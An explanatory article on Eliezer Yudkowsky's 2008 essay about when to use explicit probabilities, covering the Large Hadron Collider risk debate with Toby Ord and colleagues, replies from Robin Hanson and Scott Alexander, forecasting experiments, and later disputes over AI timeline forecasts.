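# Yudkowsky's "When (Not) To Use Probabilities" and the debate over explicit numerical estimates

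## The 2008 essay and the collider argument it answered

*When (Not) to Use Probabilities* is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 23 July 2008. Yudkowsky argues that people who have only a gut feeling about how likely something is should usually not turn that feeling into a number, calculate with it and then believe the result. He is a Bayesian, someone who holds that the laws of probability set the standard for all reasoning under uncertainty, and much of the essay explains why he thinks this advice is consistent with that view. Several of his readers thought the advice was bad. The same dispute later arose over forecasts of advanced AI and the catastrophes it might cause, a field in which people now routinely exchange such numbers.

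Yudkowsky was 28 at the time and worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a nonprofit he had founded in 2000. He worked on the danger from very capable AI, but much of his writing for the blog concerned human reasoning in general. Overcoming Bias had started in November 2006, according to its *About* page, as a group blog about moving beliefs closer to reality despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. A few dozen people contributed, but Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote most of the posts. In 2015 Yudkowsky's institute included the essay in an ebook of his posts, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, which contains 333 essays according to *Rationality*, Bensinger's web page about the book.

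### Credence, updating, Dutch books and calibration

Bayesians treat belief as a matter of degree. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1, so a person who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two rules that most Bayesians accept. The first is that credences must behave like probabilities, which means that none is negative and the credences in a full list of rival possibilities add up to 1. The second governs how credences change with new evidence. Suppose a detective has three suspects, exactly one of them guilty, and credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in their guilt. If the first suspect turns out to have a perfect alibi, the detective drops that credence to 0 and scales up the other two by a common factor until they add up to 1, which makes them 0.6 and 0.4. Changing credences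 in this way is called updating.

The best-known argument that credences should obey such rules is that breaking them exposes a person to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the person would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. In the encyclopedia's example, someone has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial. These add up to 1.05, which breaks the first rule. If credences guide betting, this person will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. The tickets cost $105 together and exactly one pays out, so the buyer loses $5 either way.

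Probabilities can be consistent in this way without being accurate, and Yudkowsky's case depends on that distinction. A man in a desert who each morning has a credence of 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in no rain is consistent, and no bookmaker can build a Dutch book against him from those two numbers, but he is wrong nearly every day. He lacks calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen.

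### The talk in Oxford

Three days before the essay appeared, Yudkowsky was in Oxford for a conference on global catastrophic risks, disasters that could kill a large part or all of humanity. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the university, hosted it at the Saïd Business School from 17 to 20 July, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* page. The provisional programme listed a lecture on AI by Yudkowsky on the Sunday morning and, about two hours later, a talk on low-probability, high-stakes risks by Rafaela Hillerbrand, Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg, all from the host institute.

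Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that CERN, the European physics laboratory, was about to switch on beneath the French-Swiss border. Some people feared that its collisions might create microscopic black holes or an exotic form of matter that would consume the Earth, and opponents had sued in Hawaii and Europe to stop the collider. CERN's safety group had reported in June that there was no basis for any conceivable threat. Its chief argument was that cosmic rays constantly produce collisions of far higher energy, on Earth and throughout the universe, and planets and stars have survived them.

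Yudkowsky does not name the speaker he criticises, but Ronald Bailey, who covered the conference for the magazine Reason, attributes the argument to Ord in *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*. Ord is also the speaker in Oxford University's recording of the lecture, *Probing the Improbable* (2009). Before the conference, the three argued in its *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. The theory behind it may be false, the model may leave something out, or someone may have made an arithmetic error. When the chance of such a flaw is much larger than the risk the expert reports, the reported risk is suspect.

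According to Reason's account, Ord gave a historical example of each way of failing. Lord Kelvin used the best physics of his day to calculate the age of the sun, but his figure was far too low because nobody yet knew of radioactivity. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb, which the United States tested in 1954, overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients, and it exploded with two and a half times the force they had calculated. Hospital staff regularly get drug doses wrong. Ord based an overall failure rate on surveys suggesting that editors of the most prominent scientific journals retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 articles. In Yudkowsky's retelling, the speaker said there was at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the collider analysis was wrong and, if it was wrong, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the collider would destroy the world.

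The mathematics that joins these two numbers is short. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, the paper that came out of the talk, write X for the catastrophe and A for the claim that the safety argument is sound. P(X|A) then means the probability of the catastrophe given that the argument is sound, and this is the only figure a safety report can supply. The probability that matters to everyone else is plain P(X), and it has two parts:

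P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The first product covers the case in which the argument holds and the catastrophe comes anyway. The second covers the case in which the argument fails. Take an imaginary report that puts some catastrophe at one in a billion. Let the chance that its argument has a flaw be one in a thousand, and let the chance of catastrophe, if there is a flaw, be one in a thousand too. Then

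P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001001

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Practically all of it comes from the second product. Had the report said one in a trillion, the answer would still have been about one in a million. With everyday risks the correction hardly matters: a reported risk of 10% would become 9.99%. With the end of the world it matters a good deal, because Ord and colleagues weigh a risk by the deaths to expect from it, and the Earth then had about 6.5 billion inhabitants. One chance in a billion of losing them all comes to six or seven expected deaths, and one in a million comes to 6,500. Ord concluded that CERN should not switch the machine on.

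Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist who had lectured at the same conference on the safety work, objected furiously. "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything," he told Ord, according to Reason. Ord replied that the analysis was meant only for experiments that put humanity's survival at stake, since people can repair other kinds of damage. When Bailey asked whether he could think of any other experiment or situation to which he would apply it, Ord looked surprised and reluctantly said no. Bailey was unpersuaded by the argument. He pointed to the cosmic rays and to Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark's calculation of a one-in-a-trillion yearly risk from such experiments. This does not quite answer the argument, because that figure also depends on the reasoning behind it being sound.

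Bailey's headline also gave the impression that Ord put the chance of doom at 1 in 1,000, and Bailey later printed a correction. Ord's overall estimate of the chance of disaster from switching on the collider was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. Multiplying the two minimum figures in Yudkowsky's account gives exactly the lower end of that range, so the two reports of the talk agree. The correction also shows that Ord had an estimate for the real collider, so Yudkowsky was not attacking a mere classroom illustration.

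### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky objected to the speaker's two figures of 1 in 1,000. He wrote that he would not have objected to the epistemology if the speaker had said only that the safety papers might contain an error, that the theory behind them might be false, that in either case some chance of disaster remained, and that CERN should therefore leave the machine off. He approached the figures through a general account of what probability theory is for.

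Yudkowsky says the laws of probability are "laws, not suggestions", but applying them exactly is often beyond anyone's power. A correct update may have a well-defined answer that even a superintelligence could not compute. He tied this to P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Years later he withdrew that justification as beside the point, because an exact update requires working out how likely the evidence is under every possible hypothesis, and no computer can finish that if the list of hypotheses is broad enough. His 2008 conclusion does not depend on which explanation is right. He argued that reasoners with limited computing power must use shortcuts, and that evolution has given human brains many that involve no numbers.

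Yudkowsky gives the example of catching a ball, which the brain's own machinery does better than explicit calculation would. A fielder could in principle draw up a probability distribution over where the ball might land, revise it with each glance, and calculate the expected value of every possible sequence of muscle movements, but anyone who tried this would drop the ball.

The laws of probability still apply to the fielder. Yudkowsky imagines offering him a choice between $10,000 if the ball lands in a particular square and $10,000 if a die comes up six. Suppose that six squares cover the whole field and that the fielder prefers the die every time. His implied probabilities for the squares then add up to less than 1, although the ball must land somewhere, and a clever bookmaker can take money from him. Yudkowsky accepts this but still tells the fielder to watch the ball, because catching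 it matters more to a professional player than having consistent probabilities. He notes that two accurate maps of the same territory will agree, but two maps can also agree and both be wrong, so there is nothing to gain from altering conflicting maps just to make them match.

He therefore distances himself from the "straw Bayesian" who tells people to make up probabilities to avoid Dutch books. He thinks people will be open to Dutch books whatever they do, because they lack the computing power to avoid them. He compares probability theory to the physics beneath everyday objects, "inescapably governing, but too expensive to calculate". He still accepts Bayesian probability, and denies only that stating a number and multiplying it brings a person closer to what the theory requires.

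He then moves from the ball to numbers that people deliberately put on their beliefs. He calls these "verbal probabilities", but psychologists use that term for words such as "likely", so "stated probabilities" is clearer. A stated probability may be worse than the wordless sense of uncertainty it came from, because putting that sense into words can lose information and nothing guarantees that the verbal parts of the brain are good at the problem. His rule is therefore "Numbers should come from numbers." A probability based on counting cases, measurement or a model has a numerical origin. An invented number, which comes from intuition alone, only appears to have one, and it mainly makes the person who holds it feel more Bayesian than he is.

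Yudkowsky concedes that writing down probabilities can expose the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking two things together more likely than one of them alone, and other inconsistencies, though it may not show how to repair them. But he worries that people who translate a faint unease into "one in a thousand" will be tempted to suppose that the things they describe this way happen about once in a thousand times. "Your brain is not so well-calibrated," he writes. Checking their calibration at that level would also be hard, since a person would need a record of several thousand such judgements to see more than a handful of the events come true.

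The comparison with catching a ball only partly supports the argument, because a fielder has caught thousands of balls and seen at once whether each attempt succeeded, while nobody has practised on colliders that might end the world. Yudkowsky words the claim cautiously. He says the built-in methods *may* do better than clumsy attempts to put things into words, and that people with nothing but a gut feeling should *probably* stay with those methods.

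His complaints about the collider figures are more specific. He argued that the numbers gave very shaky reasoning unearned authority, and that they drew attention to a single machine and away from what would follow if people applied the same reasoning elsewhere. They also created the illusion that another physics paper could change the decision by lowering the probabilities. This angered him most, and he called it the most disingenuous part of the argument, because the speakers seemed to suggest that CERN could do a bit more analysis and then switch the machine on. He says that once somebody has argued that the analysis could be wrong and that nobody knows what would happen then, no paper can remove the worry. The formula partly supports him. A new paper that lowers the reported risk from one in a billion to one in a trillion barely changes the total. To lower the total much, a paper would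 have to reduce the chance of a flaw or the chance of disaster given a flaw, and Yudkowsky's accusation was that the speakers would have chosen the same values for those whatever physicists had published.

"I cannot be sure of this statement, of course," Yudkowsky adds, "but it has a probability of 75%." He is mocking the talk by inventing a number of the kind he has been attacking. Elsewhere in the essay he says he generally writes "maybe", "probably" and "surely", and that replacing these words with "40%" or "70%" would look silly and make his thinking worse.

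Instead of the calculation, Yudkowsky proposed that people debate whether societies should ban physics experiments whenever they cannot be absolutely certain of the arguments that the experiments are safe. He expected that people considering this general rule would think about how often such things happen, recall more of the relevant history, and notice more of the consequences of adopting the rule. Mangano's outburst and Bailey's question to Ord both moved toward the general question, and Ord's difficulty in naming a second case suggests that this question reveals things the calculation does not. But people who debate the rule must still decide how much risk is too much, and Yudkowsky offers no way to do that without some idea of how large the risk is.

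The two sides disagreed less than the essay's tone suggests. Sandberg, one of the talk's three authors, posted his own notes on the conference, *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), the day after Yudkowsky's essay. He wrote that practically every disagreement there had been about some kind of probability, and that even sensible estimates have a decent chance of being wrong. In his view, simply asking people how likely something is invites bias and politics, and leads them to confuse probability with concern. But he did not think doubts about simulations and models justified complacency.

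Yudkowsky also made a wide exception to his rule for probabilities that rest on real data or a sound model, which he wants people to use. Even a weak numerical basis will probably beat a vague feeling, he writes, because "humans are terrible statisticians". By that standard Ord's two figures should be judged differently, though the essay does not do so. The 1 in 1,000 for a flawed argument was based on retraction rates, which are a rough guide because most retracted papers have little in common with a safety review by particle physicists. The 1 in 1,000 for disaster given a flaw had no numerical source, and Ord and colleagues grant that people have very little idea what value to put on it. Yudkowsky's objection therefore applies fully only to the second number, though the product of the two is no better founded than the weaker of them. He also admitted that his preference for gut feeling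 left his own attitudes to the collider inconsistent.

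## Objections to the rule and evidence from forecasting

Yudkowsky admitted that a lottery device with a known 1 in 1,000,000 chance of destroying the world would alarm him much more than the Large Hadron Collider did. Yet he doubted that he could make a million statements as well supported as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. These attitudes conflict. If he expects more than one error in a million equally confident statements, he must give each of them, including the one about the collider, a greater than one in a million chance of being wrong. By that reckoning, the collider was more dangerous than the lottery device.

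### The money pump

A reader posting as "Unknown" argued in the comments that this made Yudkowsky's preferences circular. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can be used as a money pump, because he will pay a little for each exchange and end up with what he started with, minus the payments. Unknown imagined a list of a million statements in which Yudkowsky has equal confidence, including the one about the collider, and reasoned as follows.

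1. Unknown draws a statement at random and destroys the Earth if it is false. Yudkowsky expects the list to contain more than one false statement, so he would rather Unknown played the one-in-a-million lottery.
2. Unknown draws a number from one to a million, ignores it and plays the lottery. This is the same gamble as the plain lottery.
3. Unknown changes the rule for the number 500,000. If it comes up, Unknown skips the lottery and destroys the Earth only if the collider would destroy it. Yudkowsky prefers this, because he fears the collider less than the lottery.
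4. Unknown changes the rule for 499,999 in the same way, using another statement from the list. Yudkowsky is equally confident of that one, so he should welcome this change too.
5. After a million changes every number leads to a statement and the lottery has gone. This is the gamble from step 1, which Yudkowsky had rejected in favour of the lottery.

The argument is valid if Yudkowsky is equally confident in all million statements, but not otherwise. Suppose that 999,990 statements each have a 1 in 10 million chance of being false and the other ten each have a 1 in 10 chance. The expected number of errors is about 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so Yudkowsky is right to expect more than one. If the collider statement is among the safer ones, he is also right to fear the lottery more. Nobody can sort statements this finely by intuition, so a person who pictures a million "equally" certain claims may well be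 picturing a mixed list. But Yudkowsky specified statements of equal authority, and he did not use this defense.

Other readers questioned his two attitudes. One thought a person could, in principle, make a billion statements without an error. Another said the lottery was more alarming because somebody must have built a world-destroying machine to connect to it, and machines sometimes turn on by accident. If that explains the fear, the pump does not work, because Unknown has the means to destroy the Earth in every version of the gamble and step 3 removes none of the extra danger.

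The commenter Unknown suspected that Yudkowsky was overconfident. On this theory, Yudkowsky's doubt about the million statements showed his real uncertainty, and his calm about the collider showed a bias. Unknown proposed measuring the bias by lengthening the lottery's odds until Yudkowsky feared the collider more. Yudkowsky saw difficulties on both sides. Being right a million times in a row is extremely hard, but a person also cannot give every strange claim a probability above one in a million. If two million claims exclude one another and each gets one in a million, the probabilities add up to 2, although they cannot exceed 1.

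Yudkowsky had already said in the essay that he would not change his attitudes until he could see that the change made them more accurate or more useful, not just more consistent. The money pump does not refute this, because it proves that at least one of his attitudes is wrong without showing which, and a correction chosen at random is as likely to spoil the good one as to fix the bad one. A reader who accepted that point still thought Yudkowsky should try to resolve the conflict, because careful introspection would probably show that one belief was stronger, and he could then give up the weaker. That is sensible advice, and it makes the numbers useful even though nobody would trust them as measurements, since Yudkowsky would not have found the conflict without them.

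### Picking a number and revising it

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's main co-author on the blog, rejected the rule. He pointed out that most reasoning about social questions does not start from concrete numbers, so the rule would forbid him to put numbers on most of what he thought about. He advised people to pick a number out of the air and revise it at the slightest sign that it fits badly with their other numbers. "Being forced to pick numbers can be a great and powerful discipline," he wrote, because it helps people find their errors. He thought the main danger was anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to whatever number came first.

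A starting probability need not have a sound basis, because later evidence can correct it. Suppose two people start with credences of 1% and 10% in the same claim and then see three independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The first person's credence rises to 9%, 50% and then 91%, while the second's rises to 53%, 92% and then 99%. They started a factor of ten apart and end close to agreement.

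Hanson's method works only if evidence keeps arriving and people revise their estimates as far as it requires. One reader replied that if anchoring is too strong to overcome, Hanson's warning supports the opposite of his advice, and people should avoid picking a number at all. There was also little evidence about the collider that would correct a bad guess. The method is much better suited to questions that people return to, such as how a business or an election is going, than to a single decision about an unprecedented danger.

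Another reader defended the collider calculation more directly, arguing that it is better to guess the factors and multiply them than to guess the answer. People have a gut feeling about whether the safety papers missed something, another about what would happen if they did, and a third about whether the collider will destroy the world. Since nobody can multiply by feel, the third will not equal the product of the other two and will probably be too high.

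Suppose someone puts the chance of a flaw at 1 in 100 and the chance of disaster given a flaw at 1 in 1,000. The product is 1 in 100,000. Asked directly about the collider, the same person might say 1 in 1,000 because that number feels right for something very unlikely, but it is a hundred times the risk implied by the other two estimates. If each factor is wrong by up to three times, the product is wrong by up to nine times, which is still much better than the direct guess, but if each is wrong by thirty times, the product can be wrong by nine hundred times. Guessing the factors therefore helps when people know more about the parts than about the whole. It can also mislead, as another commenter noted, because listing all the ways an event could happen makes it seem more likely.

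### What Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg could support with numbers

Sandberg had noted the difficulty in April, before the conference. In *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons* (2008), he agreed with Ord that most risk estimates assume known physics, which the collider would test, but added that it was unclear what the right kind of estimate would be.

By October, Ord and his two colleagues had assembled more evidence that a safety argument could be flawed. In a database of biomedical research, about 6 papers in 100,000 were retractions. Their statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They treat this range as a lower bound on the share of flawed papers, since a paper can be badly wrong without being retracted, though they allow that physics may be more reliable than medicine. Hospital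 staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases, and Ord and colleagues infer that 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable error rate for a simple calculation by a risk analyst. An influential safety paper for an earlier American collider needed around 30 steps, so even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake.

They also pointed to an actual flaw. The safety case for the American machine relied partly on the fact that the Earth and the stars had survived natural collisions. The machine had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that this was weaker evidence than it looked, because observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however rare survival is. The corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny, but the episode shows that experts can miss a flaw in an argument of this kind.

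Ord and colleagues agree with Yudkowsky that no new paper can remove the worry entirely, but they point out that a new, independent argument reduces it. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If disaster then has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the second argument has cut the remaining risk from one in a million to one in a billion. CERN's defenders had several such arguments. Physicists expected any black holes to decay at once. If they did not decay, they should also be unable to shed their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If both arguments failed, the long lives of dense stars showed that black holes would consume the Earth too slowly to matter. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky, although arguments from the same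 branch of physics are rarely independent enough to justify multiplying their failure rates.

Ord and colleagues had no data on the chance of disaster given a flaw, so they worked backwards from an acceptable level of risk. If society will accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and 6.5 billion lives are at stake, the probability of disaster must stay below 1,000 ÷ 6,500,000,000, or about 0.00000015. If the chance of a flaw is as low as 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

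This improves on the talk because it shows what people would have to believe to approve the machine, but Yudkowsky's objection still applies. By his account, the talk put the minimum chance of disaster given a flaw at 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%, which is under the limit. Combined with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, that gives 650 expected deaths, so the machine passes. The verdict can therefore depend on whether an unknown quantity is 0.1% or 0.15%, a difference that intuition can't detect.

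The paper also answers Mangano's objection that the argument would apply to everything. Dropping a pencil could not plausibly end the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out.

### Scott Alexander's defences

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, took up the same problem in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, online by January 2011. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. His own confidence would be much lower, because programmers write bugs and political scientists build bad models far more often than once in a billion times. A flaw could in principle mean the true chance is even higher, but Alexander says that weaker evidence should move a person back toward what they believed before seeing the model, in this case about 50%.

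Some people had put the chance of a collider disaster at around 1 in 10^22 or 1 in 10^25, based on evidence from cosmic rays. Alexander wrote that someone who is 99% sure that an argument is sound can let it reduce the probability of disaster by a factor of a hundred at most. The 99% is invented, not measured, but it is still useful because any figure a sensible person might choose would rule out 1 in 10^25. Yudkowsky worried that invented numbers lend authority to shaky reasoning, but in this example an invented number helps show that an estimate is overconfident.

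Alexander opposed Yudkowsky's rule more openly in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*. His main example is a well-known puzzle about breast cancer screening. In its usual form, 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but most doctors guess about 80%. Alexander supposes that a doctor has forgotten how common the disease is and makes up a figure. If she guesses 3% instead of 1%, Bayes' theorem gives about 20%. Even a guess of 10% gives 48%, which is still closer to the truth than the intuitive answer.

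The example is convincing, but two of the doctor's three numbers come from trials of the test, and Yudkowsky had said that any numerical basis is probably better than a vague feeling. He and Alexander disagree only about cases where every input is a guess. Still, the puzzle shows that even experienced professionals' intuition can be wrong by a factor of ten, which weakens Yudkowsky's hope that the brain's built-in methods will do better.

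In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), Alexander defends numbers mainly because they are clearer than words. An expert who thinks people are unlikely to reach Mars by 2050 might mean a 5% chance or a 25% chance, and a space agency would plan differently for each. One of Yudkowsky's readers had made the same point about his mocking "probability of 75%", saying that without the number, the reader would have guessed that Yudkowsky felt more strongly.

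Alexander also denies that giving a probability implies any particular amount of knowledge. The probability of heads is 50% for a fair coin, for a coin weighted in an unknown direction, and for an unknown process whose two outcomes a stranger has labelled heads and tails. The number is only the probability of an outcome, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask. This answers the charge that numbers are dishonest, but people who act on a number usually do need to ask. For example, ten heads in a row should barely change the estimate for a coin known to be fair but should raise it a great deal for the weighted one.

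His best evidence that such numbers mean something is Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record. Events they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, and a business that relied on their figures would do better than one that used random ones. But this supports estimates from people who have shown they are good at forecasting, not from someone making up a probability for the first time.

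### Experiments with forecasters and officials

Before the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* to introduce a test of whether numerical forecasts contain information that words would lose.

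Their data came from a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. They scored each forecast by its squared error, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.4² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it does not. Then they rounded the forecasts to imitate vaguer language and scored them again. With three categories, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. The table gives the median increase in error.

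| Forecasters | Two categories | Three categories | Seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 22.1% | 7.3% | 1.2% |
| Untrained people working alone | 9.9% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| "Superforecasters" (the top 2% each year) | 141.7% | 54.7% | 10.2% |

Yudkowsky said he would do worse if he replaced "maybe", "probably" and "surely" with numbers. Replacing the forecasters' numbers with three words would have discarded information. The best forecasters would have lost the most accuracy, though their percentage losses look large partly because their errors were small to begin with. Seven well-defined phrases would have made most people's forecasts only slightly less accurate. An hour of training made people better at using fine distinctions, and so did working in teams, but education and skill with numbers made no clear difference.

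However, everyone in the tournament answered in numbers, so Friedman and colleagues could not test Yudkowsky's suspicion that turning a feeling into a number damages the judgement itself. The results at the extremes also give him some support. Rounding forecasts below about 14% or above about 86% made the typical result for the whole pool slightly more accurate, although it made the average worse. Many people had evidently been too sure of themselves. Most of these forecasts were still far less extreme than one in a thousand, let alone one in a million.

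Intelligence agencies have long followed something like Yudkowsky's rule. The US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts in 2015 that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood, and an earlier American intelligence report explained that numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this concern in survey experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online. Participants who read numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather information first. An illusion of rigour should have had the opposite effect, so the result counts against Yudkowsky's claim that numbers give shaky reasoning undue authority.

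The result changed when people had to produce the estimates themselves. In *How Quantifying Probability Assessments Influences Analysis and Decision Making*, an earlier version of the study, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2016) reported that using numbers instead of words made people more overconfident, especially those whose judgement was already poor. This is the best experimental support for Yudkowsky's essay. It suggests that an invented number is more dangerous to the person who invents it than to the people who read it, and Yudkowsky warned mainly that people fool themselves with such numbers.

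The fault seems to be partly correctable. In a study of 1,894 national security officials, *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Practice also matters, and the tournament's forecasters had plenty. Each made at least 25 predictions in a year, on average about eleven weeks before the answer was due, and could see how often they had been wrong. Someone who estimates the chance that a new machine will end the world only once gets no such feedback.

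## AI timelines and estimates of catastrophe, 2021 to 2025

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, applied his rule to AI timelines, forecasts of when AI of a given power will arrive. He wrote the essay as an imaginary argument with forecasters from several decades. When one of them presses him for his own view, he answers that naming particular years harms people's thinking, and that he has avoided turning his intuitions into probabilities because he fears the results "will be stupider than my intuitions". He concedes that his behaviour seems to reveal a distribution whose median, the year by which arrival is as likely as not, falls "well before 2050", though he had never tried to force himself to produce an exact median.

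### Cotra's forecast

He was attacking a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the research on AI safety. Cotra estimated when someone would build "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She put the chance at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Scott Alexander explains Cotra's method in *Biological Anchors* (2022). She compared the computation needed to train an AI as capable as the human brain with the computation anyone could afford. The brain performs very roughly 10^15 basic arithmetic operations a second, and she assumed that the AI would need ten times as many. Training takes vastly more computation than running the finished system. She estimated from the way existing systems scale that training would take 10^30, 10^33 or 10^36 operations, depending on whether the AI would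 need minutes, hours or years to find out if an action had worked. She added estimates based on a human childhood (10^24), the size of the human genome (10^33) and all the nervous systems in the history of evolution (10^41), then took a weighted average of them all. At 2020 prices, 10^33 operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Her estimated date therefore depended on how fast chips would get cheaper, how much more companies would spend, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation required.

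Yudkowsky thought this method could not work. In his view, the date depends on the available computing power, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first makes a neat graph. He compared the forecast to a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were true, nobody could date the end of the world without knowing today's minimum, and a guess of 200 with generous error bars would not help. He wanted people to discard the whole model so that it could not influence them. He also suspected that the report's many alternative calculations would give it more authority with readers, a complaint he had also made about the collider figures.

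In the dialogue, the imaginary foundation protests that a Bayesian has to get a probability distribution from somewhere. Yudkowsky's answer is milder than his 2008 rule. He grants that anyone who plans acts as if some dates were more likely than others, and that Bayesians may write this down as a distribution if they admit that it comes from intuition and don't expect it to be very good.

He also rejects the idea that modesty requires a more spread-out, and therefore later, forecast. A forecast with a median 50,000 years away is extremely spread out, but it implies about 99% confidence that nobody will build such an AI in the next thousand years, which most people would call overconfident.

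The practical reply is that people need a probability distribution to plan by. A student choosing between a six-year doctorate and an immediate job in AI safety has to consider how likely it is that the important work will be over in six years, and a foundation has to decide how much to spend now and how much to save. *Broad Timelines* argues that people should spread their probabilities over a wide range of dates and make decisions based on that range. Yudkowsky recommended a general policy that would still work with two years' warning or less. That is sensible preparation for an emergency, but it doesn't help the student much, because always acting as if two years remain means giving up a lot if thirty do. The student needs at least a rough idea of the odds to judge whether that sacrifice is worthwhile.

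Carl Shulman, another AI forecasting researcher, defended Cotra's emphasis on hardware in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. Computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the human labour devoted to AI by only a few, so he thought forecasters should pay most attention to the input that had changed most.

Alexander returned to the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Cotra had been nearly right about spending and the price of computation, but she had underestimated progress in algorithms. She had assumed they would become about 30% more efficient each year, and they became about three times as efficient each year. Over a decade, the first rate multiplies the value of a given amount of computation by 14 and the second by 59,000. When another analyst put recent measurements into an updated version of the model, it gave a date of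 2030. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input.

Yudkowsky was right that 2052 was too late, but his reasons have held up less well. He expected new methods to overtake the ones Cotra was extrapolating, and he guessed that a scaled-up GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Alexander thinks this change of method hasn't happened. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that models which compute for longer before answering are the kind of change Yudkowsky meant, and that averaging several guesses is useless if the process that produces them is disconnected from reality. This is a fair criticism of the evolution estimate, but the biggest error was in an ordinary input. People could find and correct that error because Cotra had published a value for the input,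 whereas nobody can inspect Yudkowsky's intuition in the same way.

According to Alexander, most discussion by February 2026 ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and Cotra had moved her median to 2040 in 2022. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, about double its author's previous figure, and calls such guesses unstable. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra reported that forecasts she had made on 14 January looked much too conservative a month later.

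### Scoring Yudkowsky

The prediction "well before 2050" fits a median of 2027 or 2040 equally well. Critics objected that someone who avoids numbers also avoids being scored. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, examined Yudkowsky's record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) and concluded that people should trust Yudkowsky no more than any other clever person who has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel acknowledges that he selected bad predictions. The two he considers clearest both had dates. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and in 2001 he expected his own small team to build a superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

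Garfinkel lists Yudkowsky's later claims as more disputable. One is his 2008 view that a small team with little computing power might suddenly build an AI able to transform the world. Events have made that view look doubtful, but it had no deadline. A forecaster who stops giving dates after two bad misses may have learned a good lesson, but he also makes it hard to tell whether his judgement has improved.

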